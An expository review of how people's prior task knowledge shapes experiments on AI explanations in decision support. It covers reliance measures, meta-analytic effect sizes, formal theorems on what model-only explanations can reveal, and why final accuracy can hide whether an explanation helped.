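# Measuring and controlling human intuitions in experiments on explanations for AI-assisted decisions

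## AI advice, explanations and what people already believe

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model makes a prediction about a case and a person makes the final decision. For example, a loan officer sees a model's estimate of whether an applicant will repay, a judge sees a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis. Most of these models are too complex for a user to work out the reasons for a particular prediction. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore build methods that attach an explanation to each prediction. They hope these explanations will help people follow good predictions and override bad ones.

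Testing that hope requires experiments with people, who bring their own beliefs to the task. Someone guessing a stranger's income already believes that surgeons earn more than cashiers and that working longer hours brings in more money. She interprets both the model's prediction and its explanation in light of those beliefs. Most experimenters have recorded only how good participants' final answers were, which leaves unclear how the explanation affected those answers and what participants would have worked out without it.

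### One trial, step by step

Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used a task that is typical of the field. The participant sees a profile from 2018 US census data, with the person's age, type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, weekly hours, sex and race, and judges whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Imagine that the profile describes a truck driver of 45 who finished high school and works 55 hours a week. In its fullest form, a trial runs like this:

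1. The participant reads the profile and gives her own answer. She thinks of the overtime and picks "above $50,000".
2. The model's prediction appears: "below $50,000".
3. An explanation appears, for example a bar chart in which education and occupation have bars pointing towards a lower income and weekly hours a bar pointing towards a higher one.
4. She gives her final answer, keeping her own or switching to the model's. The experimenter checks it against the income in the census record.

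Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran this sequence with 27 people solving visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing panel. Participants got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanation therefore made people more confident without making them more accurate, which could be seen only because the answer and the explanation were shown one at a time.

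Some experiments ask participants for their own answer before showing the AI's prediction, while others show the case and the prediction together. Asking first gives a baseline and shows on which cases the participant already agreed with the model. But Valerie Chen and colleagues point out that people who have just committed to an answer may be less willing to follow the AI, and that few real decision aids work this way. As a compromise, they had participants answer all 16 cases alone, then go through the same cases in a new order with the prediction and explanation on screen. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used a multi-step procedure and 20 used novices, whose beliefs about the task are mostly everyday ones.

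### Kinds of explanation

The bar chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. Valerie Chen and colleagues used LIME, which fits a simple linear model that approximates the complex one near the case being explained, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores. For text, the display usually colours the words that contributed most.

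Example-based explanations show similar cases instead. For the truck driver, the screen would show the two most similar people in the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the true income for each. A participant who sees that the model got one of them wrong has some reason to doubt its prediction for the truck driver. However, copying the neighbours' true answers gives only 63% accuracy on the income task.

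A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, the model would have predicted "above $50,000" for this driver if the driver had a bachelor's degree. A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain answer, such as "driver, no college, therefore below $50,000". An anchor is a type of rule that identifies feature values that keep the prediction the same, whatever the other values are. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) groups anchors with counterfactuals, as their logical opposite.

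Language models can also give written reasons for a prediction. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o predict incomes and students' results and then justify each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. For the driver, it might write that he works long hours but that his schooling outweighs them. LIME computes its scores by probing the model it explains, whereas a language model writes its justification along with its answer and can write a convincing one for a wrong answer.

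### What counts as an intuition

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chacha Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) call the participant's prior beliefs task-specific human intuitions, or *H*. Their definition doesn't require these beliefs to be true. In prostate cancer diagnosis, *H* includes knowing where the prostate is and that dark areas on the scan are associated with tumours. In predicting reoffending, it may include the belief that older people reoffend less.

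Chacha Chen and colleagues use "intuition" rather than "belief" because people do not normally call knowledge a belief, and rather than "prior" because an explanation can itself call up an intuition. Our participant may not have thought about marital status until she saw a long bar beside it. Explanations mainly engage two sorts of intuition. A relevance intuition is a belief about which features matter to the answer, for instance that race should play no part in predicting reoffending. A mechanism intuition is a belief about how a feature changes the answer, for instance that more education means less reoffending.

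Valerie Chen and colleagues use "intuition" more broadly, for any belief or rule of thumb that people bring to the decision from knowledge, experience, instinct or pattern recognition. In a think-aloud study with 26 participants, they found intuitions about the outcome, the features and the limitations of AI. The last kind is about AI rather than the task, so someone who knows nothing about the professions in a set of biographies can still be convinced that computers misread such texts.

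The narrower sense of task-specific intuition is more useful for designing experiments. It covers what a person already believes or knows about the task at hand, whether true or false. It excludes general skills, such as reading a bar chart or distinguishing the colours of a heat map, and beliefs about AI. For example, Cohen and colleagues told their participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, which gave them a belief about the AI but didn't help them with the puzzles. An experimenter who replaces the word "education" with "feature 3" removes the belief that education raises income, but participants can still read the chart and still have whatever trust in computers they had before.

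### Tasks people know and tasks they do not

How much intuition people can bring depends on the task. Chacha Chen and colleagues distinguish emulation tasks from discovery tasks, following Lai and colleagues' *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which tested ways to teach people the patterns a model had found in fake hotel reviews. In an emulation task, people already know the correct answers and the model learns to imitate them, for example by naming the topic of an article or the object in a photograph. In a discovery task, people do not fully know the answers, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a hotel review is fake. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, and guessing incomes is closer to discovery, although everybody has partly correct ideas about it.

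People recognise a wrong prediction without help in tasks at the emulation end, but at the discovery end they may have nothing to compare the explanation with. Chacha Chen and colleagues argue formally that, without that comparison, an explanation of the model cannot show people where the model errs.

### Reliance and complementary performance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, and here it means how often a person follows the model when their own answer would have been different. It is easy to confuse with agreement, which is how often the person's final answer matches the model's across all cases. Suppose a participant judges ten profiles. Her own answer would have matched the model's on six, and she switches to the model's answer on two of the other four. Agreement is then eight out of ten, or 80%, while reliance is two out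 of four, or 50%. A participant who never looks at the prediction can still score high on agreement if she and the model are both usually right. Terminology varies between papers, and Marusich and colleagues use "reliance" for the share of all trials on which people gave the AI's answer, which is called agreement here.

If the model was wrong in one of the two cases where she switched to its answer, she gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one. This is overreliance, which means following the model when doing so makes the decision worse. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Researchers call reliance appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly.

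A person reaches complementary performance when she does better with AI advice than either she or the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. People classifying images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

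### The mixed results

Chacha Chen and colleagues tried to explain why experiments on explanations kept giving mixed and sometimes negative results. Newer experiments have not settled the matter. Marusich and colleagues tested 320 people and found that adding written reasons, persuasive or not, did not make them meaningfully more accurate than showing the AI's prediction alone. The reasons led people to give the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. The re-analysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found that explanations reliably improved people's detection of deceptive text in one earlier experiment but barely helped them judge the sentiment of texts in another.

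In a larger experiment with their visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found no significant gain from adding written reasons to the prediction. In the same paper, people answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, scored 72.5% with written reasons and 48.5% with only the prediction. The results may differ because readers can check a verbal argument against what they know but cannot do the same with a visual pattern. The quality of the reasons could also explain the difference, since they came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions. The groups also had only 20 people each.

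Meta-analyses pool many such experiments. The first on explanations, by Schemmer and colleagues in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), covered only nine articles, and Haag's covered 27. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone studied human-AI combinations with or without explanations. Their 2024 analysis covers 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. All estimates below are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group means divided by their common standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

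| Comparison | *g* (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) |
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) |
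| AI with explanation against no support | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | Haag |
| AI with explanation against AI prediction alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | Haag |

AI advice helps people, but on average they would do better still by leaving the decision to the person or the AI, whichever is stronger. Explanations add very little. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.09 means that the average participant with explanations beats about 54% of those without them. Even this may overstate the benefit. In the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, *g* was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The effects of feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly.

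The results are slightly more consistent than "mixed" suggests. When Haag removed five outlying estimates, the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. Most comparisons therefore found something close to a tiny benefit, and a few found very different effects. The analysis cannot identify what made those few different. Haag could not test the role of users' trust or their familiarity with AI, because most studies did not report them, and participants' beliefs about the task were not among the factors.

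Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In 2026 they found larger gains over unaided people in studies where the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). They call this result exploratory, and the studies with explanations may well differ from the others in other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, found a more suggestive pattern when they checked whether participants in the 2024 data were told the correct answer after each case. People given explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better of human and AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but it rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues conclude that people need feedback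 to learn when the AI is reliable. Feedback also teaches people about the task, so the results would fit the view that explanations help only people who have some task knowledge. No study in the data experimentally varied feedback, and none recorded what participants knew before or after.

### Remove, supply or measure

Chacha Chen and colleagues ask experimenters to either control participants' intuitions or measure them. Experimenters can remove intuitions by hiding the names of the features or setting the task in an invented world, so that participants' existing knowledge doesn't apply. They can also supply intuitions by teaching every participant the same facts before the first trial, such as which features matter and in which direction. Alternatively, they can leave intuitions as they are and measure them, either by asking participants for an answer and a list of the important features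 before showing the prediction, or by having participants talk through each decision as they make it.

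## Why an explanation of the model cannot by itself reveal its errors

Chacha Chen and colleagues base their advice to control or measure intuitions on a formal argument about what people can learn from an explanation. They conclude that people can learn how a model behaves from an explanation computed from the model alone, but that without task knowledge they cannot learn from it what the correct answers are or when the model is wrong.

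### Three functions and a person's version of each

The task decision boundary, *f*, is the true rule that links each input to its correct answer. The model decision boundary, *g*, is the rule the model uses to predict an answer for each input. (This *g* is unrelated to Hedges' *g*.) Model error, *z*(*X*), is 1 if *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*) and 0 if they are equal.

On a chart of census data, each person is a dot placed by years of education and weekly working hours. One line separates people who earn more than $50,000 from those who earn less. A second line separates people the model predicts earn more than $50,000 from those it predicts earn less. The dots between the two lines are the model's errors. Real incomes do not divide this neatly, because two people with the same education and hours can earn different amounts. Chacha Chen and colleagues note that one can also treat the two lines and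 the errors as probabilities.

For a single case *X*, the functions return a correct answer *Y*, a prediction *Ŷ* and an error indicator *Z*. A person has her own, possibly mistaken, version of each, marked with a superscript H.

| Concept | Function | Value for one case | Person's version | Question about the truck driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task decision boundary | *f* | *Y* | *f*ᴴ, *Y*ᴴ | Does he earn more than $50,000? |
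| Model decision boundary | *g* | *Ŷ* | *g*ᴴ, *Ŷ*ᴴ | What does the model predict for him? |
| Model error | *z* | *Z* | *z*ᴴ, *Z*ᴴ | Is the model's prediction wrong? |

Experimenters measure a person's understanding by asking her one of these questions about many cases and counting how often she is right. Chacha Chen and colleagues sorted 32 earlier papers by which of the three kinds of understanding they measured, and every paper measured at least one. Forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a new case, measures understanding of the model decision boundary. The accuracy of final decisions measures understanding of the task decision boundary.

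The framework also includes the person's task-specific intuitions, *H*, which produce her versions of all three functions. Its last element is the explanation, *E*, the output of a procedure that works only on the model. Neither LIME nor a counterfactual method uses the correct answer for the case. Chacha Chen and colleagues also assume that *Ŷ* is the best prediction *g* can give, which excludes a model whose explanation contains information that would have corrected its bad answer.

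### Diagrams and the *show* operator

The proofs use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In one half of the diagram, *X* and *g* lead to *Ŷ*, and *Y* and *Ŷ* together lead to *Z*. In the other half, *H* leads to the person's versions. A set of rules called d-separation determines whether there is an open path between two variables, through which one can carry information about the other. At first, no open path connects the two halves. For a given case and given intuitions, the person's guesses have no connection to the truth unless one assumes that her intuitions are connected to it.

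The arrows among the person's own guesses could also point either way. She may think the model is wrong because she has worked out a different answer, or she may choose a different answer because she distrusts the model.

Chacha Chen and colleagues introduce an operator, *show*, to represent a person receiving a piece of information. *Show*(*Ŷ*) means that she sees the model's prediction. The operator adds an arrow from *Ŷ* to *Ŷ*ᴴ and deletes every other arrow into *Ŷ*ᴴ, because she no longer has to guess what the model predicts. Unlike the standard *do* operator of causal analysis, which sets a variable to a chosen value, *show* changes only how the person forms her beliefs, which can add arrows or settle undecided ones.

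The same operator describes task knowledge, because an emulation task amounts to *show*(*Y*). Someone who knows *Y* and sees *Ŷ* can determine *Z* just by comparing them. In a discovery task, someone who sees *Ŷ* still knows neither *Y* nor *Z*, and her guess about either one could influence her guess about the other. If her decisions improve, she may have become better at spotting errors, or she may have learned the answers from the predictions.

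### The two theorems

Theorem 1 applies when the person does not see the prediction. An explanation computed from *g* alone can then improve her understanding of the model decision boundary, so that her guesses about the predictions correlate more strongly with the actual ones. The proof starts from the fact that, without an explanation, no path connects *Ŷ*ᴴ to *Ŷ* for a given case. The model produces both the prediction and the explanation, so once the person sees *E*, a path runs from *Ŷ* back to *g* and forward through *E* to *Ŷ*ᴴ. The theorem shows only that improvement is possible, since a real person may ignore or misread the explanation.

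Theorem 2 applies when the person sees the prediction, as in most experiments. An explanation computed from *g* alone then cannot improve her understanding of the task decision boundary or of model error beyond what the prediction provides. In an emulation task, this follows because she knows the answer and can compare the prediction with it. In a discovery task, the proof relies on the missing path, which makes *E* independent of both *Y* and *Z* given *g* and *X*. Since *g* provides no better estimate of *Y* than *Ŷ*, a person without intuitions does best to follow the prediction, whatever the explanation contains.

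Complementary performance is therefore impossible in discovery tasks without extra assumptions about human intuitions. Someone who copies every prediction scores as well as the model. To score higher, she must override some predictions, and in a two-way choice this raises her score only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 cases and she overrides ten at random. On average, she turns eight correct answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into correct ones, and finishes with 74 correct.

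Chacha Chen and colleagues illustrate both theorems with an alien who has to sort texts by topic without understanding human language. The model labels a text "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien sees this word only as a string of bits, but it can learn that the model associates the string with "sports" and predict the model's label for the next text that contains it, as Theorem 1 allows. It doesn't learn from the explanation what makes a text about sports. If the model gives the same label to an obituary of a senator who played basketball at college, a human reader sees that the word is incidental and doubts the label, while the alien has no reason to doubt it.

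Sorting texts by topic, which is an emulation task for people, is a discovery task for the alien. Unlike the alien, a software developer debugging the same model knows the correct topics, so when an explanation improves her understanding of the model's decision boundary, she can infer where the model will fail.

A person may also have facts about the case that the model lacks. For example, a doctor may examine a patient when the model has only a scan. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) attributes the potential for complementary performance to such extra information. This is compatible with the corollary, because the doctor needs task knowledge to interpret what she sees.

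### How intuitions make an explanation useful

An explanation becomes useful when it activates intuitions that correlate with model error. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from *E* to *H*, and the person's judgement of whether the model is wrong is no longer independent of whether it is. In a two-way choice, a person who knows the model's prediction is wrong can infer the correct answer from it, so better judgement of errors leads to better decisions.

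Someone who believes that race should play no part in predicting reoffending (a relevance intuition) has grounds to doubt a prediction if the explanation gives race a large weight. Someone who believes that education reduces reoffending (a mechanism intuition) will doubt a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant has a degree. People may hold both beliefs before they see an explanation, but they can't use them to judge the model until they see what information it used.

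The gain depends on whether these intuitions are true. Chacha Chen and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the word "Chicago" in fake hotel reviews. They first present it as a word that people rightly recognise as irrelevant to whether a review is genuine, and later as a real clue that people fail to appreciate. In the data from *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, it is a real clue. The data set covers 20 Chicago hotels, with 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 by online workers who had to imagine a stay. People who imagine a stay tend to name the city because they have no particular street or neighbourhood to describe. A participant who dismisses a "deceptive" prediction because the city's name seems irrelevant will therefore often reject a correct one.

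The second use of "Chicago" shows how explanations can expand intuitions. A participant sees the word highlighted, wonders why, and works out that people who were never there write in generalities. In the diagram, *E* changes her intuitions for the next case. But if she only memorises that "Chicago" means "deceptive", she has learned a piece of *g* and can do no better with it than the model does. The theory behind the clue is more useful, because with it she can look for other vague descriptions and see that the clue may fail when a genuine guest mentions the city for some other reason. To arrive at that theory, she has to know something about how people write.

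Even people with correct intuitions can misjudge a model's answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives two reasons. First, a model can be wrong for a plausible reason. For example, it might call a film review positive and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects, when the review ends in disappointment. Second, a model can be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Intuitions work best on glaring faults, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung.

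### The person does not know the model

The proof of Theorem 2 takes *g* as given, as if the person had the whole model in front of her. In fact she sees one prediction, and an explanation may tell her something about *g* that the prediction leaves out. (The experiment in the same paper cannot settle the matter, since it does not test the theorems directly, as Chacha Chen and colleagues acknowledge.)

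An explanation may reveal how close the model's score was to the threshold between two predictions. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, divides the credit for a prediction among the features using Shapley values from game theory. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, reports a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg on an extended family of these values, which always sum to the model's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's average score for "above $50,000" is 0.30, and the truck driver's bars add 0.25 for hours and 0.10 for age and subtract 0.12 for education and 0.05 for occupation. His score is 0.48, just short of the 0.50 needed for "above". A participant who sees only the word "below" cannot distinguish him from someone with a score of 0.03. If the model's scores are any guide to its accuracy, she can infer from the bars that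 an error is more likely here, without any beliefs about incomes.

Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric for Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea to build a confidence measure from attributions. Both the measure and the model's accuracy were low on inputs unlike the training data and on inputs designed to fool the model. According to Jha and colleagues, the measure requires only the trained model, not the training data or a separate set of correct answers. So the half of Theorem 2 about model error is too strong when applied to a person who sees only the label. Chacha Chen and colleagues could correctly reply that such a measure adds nothing beyond *g*, but participants do not have *g*.

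The corollary holds despite this objection. In a two-way choice, a prediction with a 52% chance of being right is still the better bet, so the alien should follow it, and knowing that the call was close won't improve its score. That information is useful when one mistake is worse than the other. For example, a doctor may order a biopsy even though "no tumour" is slightly more likely. It is also useful to someone with knowledge of her own. A participant who is fairly sure that the driver's overtime takes him above $50,000 has more reason to override a prediction at 52% than one at 97%. She could achieve complementary performance this way, but only by using her intuitions.

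*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) points out that many attribution methods depend on the model's confidence, which in neural networks can far exceed accuracy on new examples. An explanation may then make a wrong prediction look as reliable as a correct one.

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested how much attributions help predict whether a model's answers are correct, beyond the model's own confidence. They gave a question-answering model passages to which earlier researchers had added a misleading sentence. The model's confidence alone predicted which answers were correct with 62.6% accuracy. A second program, trained on 500 questions with known answers, reached 63.6% using the confidence scores, the lengths of passage and answer, and the types of words in the text. Adding LIME scores for those types of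 words raised its accuracy to 70.3%. On two other sets of questions, the LIME scores added only about one percentage point.

The attributions thus contained information about errors that the confidence scores lacked, but the program needed information from outside the model to use it. Ye and Durrett chose which types of words to track, relying for instance on the relevance intuition that a sound answer depends on the proper nouns in the question. The program then learned from the 500 known answers which patterns accompanied errors.

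The assumption that *Ŷ* is the best prediction *g* can give may also be wrong for language models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three models and trained a simple classifier to judge whether a candidate answer was correct from a model's internal activations. The classifier ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on the model's output probabilities, by an average relative margin of 40%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. An explanation based on these activations could therefore be better informed than the answer it accompanies. But training the classifier also required about 2,000 questions with known answers, which cannot be computed from the model alone, so the alien could not have built it.

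Ignorance of the model also makes its advice harder to use. Even copying the prediction is sensible only for someone who believes that the model does better than chance. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analysed a rational person who has her own estimate of some quantity and receives an AI's estimate of unknown quality. If she knew exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in them. Since she does not, she needs three quantities to be sure of a benefit:

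- δ, the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth that she considers possible;
- γ, the largest covariance between the AI's errors and her own that she considers possible;
- *s*, the share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise.

In Byun and Wilder's basic model, with normally distributed errors, a rule that gives the AI's estimate positive weight and is certain to beat her own estimate exists only if γ < δ × *s*. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other, any positive δ is enough. The more her errors resemble the AI's, the more accurate the AI has to be, or the less accurate she has to be on her own. In real forecasting and social-science data, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, which makes the condition harder to meet. Their analysis covers predictions without explanations.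 An explanation might help her see whether the AI's reasons overlap with hers, but only if she has reasons of her own to compare.

### Limited attention and costly checking

Theorem 2 describes what an ideal reasoner could learn, and Chacha Chen and colleagues present it as an upper bound on understanding. People fall short of that bound, so explanations can still help them in another way. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves that explanations add no information for a perfectly rational agent who already sees the features, then considers one who perceives them only in blurred form. A participant who skims the profile may overlook the driver's 55-hour week until she sees a long bar beside it. The explanation contains nothing new, but it takes less effort to use than the profile. This benefit also requires task knowledge, since the participant must know what long hours imply about income.

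Checking an answer can likewise take much less effort than finding one. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help decisions to the extent that they let people verify the prediction. Suppose a person asks an AI whether a maze has a way out, and it answers "yes" and draws a route. Tracing the route is much quicker than solving the maze. If the route crosses a wall, she ignores it and solves the maze herself. This way she can do better than either she or the AI would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

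The maze looks like a counterexample to Theorem 2 because the route comes from the model alone. The route does not help the alien, who does not know that walls block the way, and Fok and Weld agree that verification requires task knowledge. But the maze does expose a gap in the proof for emulation tasks, because the proof assumes that anyone who knows the rule already knows the answer to every case. A person can know what counts as a way out and still need several minutes to find one. Explanations can save her that time, and reduce her errors if she would otherwise give up or guess.

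Fok and Weld classified 29 results from published experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five, including ones with mazes and trivia questions. In all five, the person with AI advice did better than either the person or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but there the AI's prediction and confidence score had been enough to achieve it without an explanation. They made these judgements after the results were known, so the pattern fits their theory but is not a real test of it.

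Many of the decisions researchers study cannot be verified at all. For example, nobody can confirm today that a defendant will reoffend in two years. Even in the maze, a route can only verify that there is a way out, since a route that crosses a wall does not rule out another one that works.

### Explanations that contain correct answers

Theorem 2 covers only explanations computed from *g*. It does not cover the example-based display for the truck driver, which shows two similar people and their true incomes, because those incomes come from the census. Such a display could help even the alien. If the model labelled the three most similar texts "sports" but their true label was "politics", the alien would have reason to doubt the label "sports" on the text in front of it.

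Chacha Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information. For instance, the display could show that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. With enough of these figures, someone who began with no intuitions could in principle beat the model by overriding it wherever it is usually wrong. The corollary still holds if the figures count as intuitions once she has learned them, but then it means little more than that nobody can correct a model without information about the correct answers. The model's developers could also use these figures to fix the model, which would remove her advantage.

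Showing people a few correct answers may not be enough for them to learn a difficult pattern. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, some participants studied ten reviews with the true label, the prediction and the highlighted words. After this or other training, people were about 60% accurate when they judged new reviews without help, while the simpler of the two models was 86% accurate.

Written reasons can bring in outside facts too. An AI asked where Albert Einstein was born might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. Fok and Weld consider this conclusive. Because the reader trusts the source independently of the model, the passage gives her information about *f*. If a language model writes the supporting sentence, she has to look the fact up before the sentence can give her that information. Even a fact she has checked may not settle the case,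 because the average pay of truck drivers is easy to look up, but this driver may earn more or less.

### Learning over many cases

Both theorems concern a single case and treat the person's intuitions as fixed. Chacha Chen and colleagues note that the real aim is often global understanding, which means understanding *f*, *g* or *z* across many cases. They add time steps to the diagrams so that what a person sees in one case can change her intuitions for the next.

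This gives explanations a purpose in emulation tasks that Theorem 2 does not cover. A developer who reads a mislabelled text can tell that the label is wrong without an explanation. But if an explanation shows that the model relied on the sender's email address, she can infer that it will make the same mistake with other messages from that address, and decide whether the fault is worth fixing.

In discovery tasks, the alien may be able to predict the model's labels perfectly after seeing a thousand texts with predictions and explanations. It will still not know which labels are wrong, because everything it has learned about topics came from the model.

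## Why the accuracy of final decisions does not show whether an explanation helped

Researchers usually test an explanation by comparing how often people answer correctly with it and without it. Suppose that people guessing incomes score 70% when they see only the model's prediction and 76% when they also see a bar chart explaining it. The chart may have helped them see where the model was wrong, or it may merely have impressed them and led them to follow a good model more often. Either could produce the six-point gain, so final accuracy does not show which one happened.

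### What final accuracy consists of

In a two-way choice, let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The person overrides right advice in a share *c* of all cases and loses a correct answer each time. She overrides wrong advice in a share *w* of all cases and gains a correct answer each time. Therefore:

- final accuracy = *a* − *c* + *w*
- agreement = 1 − *c* − *w*

An explanation can change *c*, *w* or both, but accuracy depends only on the difference between them. (With more than two options, an override of wrong advice adds to accuracy only if the person also finds the correct answer.)

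How often a person agrees with an AI does not determine how accurate her decisions are. Suppose the AI is right in two-thirds of cases and she agrees with it in two-thirds. She scores 100% if she overrides only the AI's errors, but 33.3% if she overrides only correct advice. At 90% agreement, she overrides one case in ten, so her score must be within ten points of the AI's, between 56.7% and 76.7%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) uses the same example but gives a range of 43.3% to 77.7% for 90% agreement, which is impossible with so few overrides.

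Accuracy also doesn't show how often people agreed with the AI. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half of its advice at random, which gives them 50% accuracy. One explanation lowers agreement to 30% and another raises it to 90%, but both raise accuracy to 60%, so an experimenter who recorded only accuracy would call them equally good. With the first explanation, people override all of the AI's errors and more than half of its correct advice. With the second, they override only 10% of its advice, all of it correct.

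If a paper reports the AI's accuracy, agreement and final accuracy for a two-way choice, readers can work out *c* and *w* from the two equations. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which people made predictions about criminal defendants. The AI was right in about 67.4% of cases, people agreed with it in 85.9%, and their final accuracy was 61.5%. So they overrode correct advice in 10.0% of cases and wrong advice in 4.1%. Overriding the same number of cases at random would be expected to give 9.5% and 4.6%. The overrides were therefore no better than chance, which is hard to tell from the final accuracy alone.

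### Changes that cancel out

Jakubik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 121 people decided whether to grant 12 loans. The AI's recommendation was right for eight of them, based on an estimate of which decision would have been more profitable. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the predicted financial outcome of lending and of not lending, and a third saw each feature's importance in the model.

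Showing people predicted outcomes changed how they used the advice but barely changed their accuracy, which was 65.9% with the recommendation alone and 65.5% with predicted outcomes. People who saw predicted outcomes followed wrong advice more often (70.9%, against 62.0%) and also followed right advice more often (83.8%, against about 80%). As a result, *w* fell from 12.7% to 9.7% of all cases and *c* from 13.5% to 10.8%, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Overriding equally often but at random would have given an accuracy of about 58% with the recommendation alone and 60% with predicted outcomes. People shown predicted outcomes beat that baseline by less, which indicates a slight loss in their ability to tell right advice from wrong that the accuracy figures alone don't show.

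The increase came mostly from cases where the screen predicted a loss, which suggests that participants were avoiding losses rather than judging the AI's reasoning. But with about 40 people per group, the increase in following wrong advice could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14). In a larger sample, Marusich and colleagues also found that their written reasons changed agreement (*p* = 0.03) but not accuracy (*p* = 0.44).

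### Blind following

Agreeing with the AI more often usually raises or lowers a person's accuracy, depending on the AI. For example, a person might be right 60% of the time on her own, with errors independent of the AI's. When they disagree, she follows the AI in a share *p* of cases, with no idea which of them is right.

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on her own, her errors are independent of the AI's, and she adopts the AI's answer with probability *p* when they disagree. If the AI is 80% accurate, it is right and she is wrong in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, while she is right and it is wrong in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. Her final accuracy is 0.60 + 0.32*p* − 0.12*p*, or 0.60 + 0.20*p*. If the AI is 50% accurate, the two shares are 20% and 30%, and her final accuracy is 0.60 − 0.10*p*.

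Now suppose an explanation makes the AI look more competent, and its only effect is to raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.8. Accuracy rises from 70% to 76% with the first AI but falls from 55% to 52% with the second. Two research teams could therefore test the same explanation on the same kind of people, see the same change in behaviour, and publish opposite conclusions about whether the explanation helped.

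In general, suppose a person's accuracy alone is *h*, the AI's accuracy is *a*, and she adopts the AI's answer with probability *p*, regardless of whether it is right. Her final accuracy is then *h* + *p*(*a* − *h*). This holds even if her errors resemble the AI's, because following the AI does not change her accuracy in cases where both are right or both are wrong. More blind following therefore raises accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than the person, and the increase is larger when the gap between them is wider.

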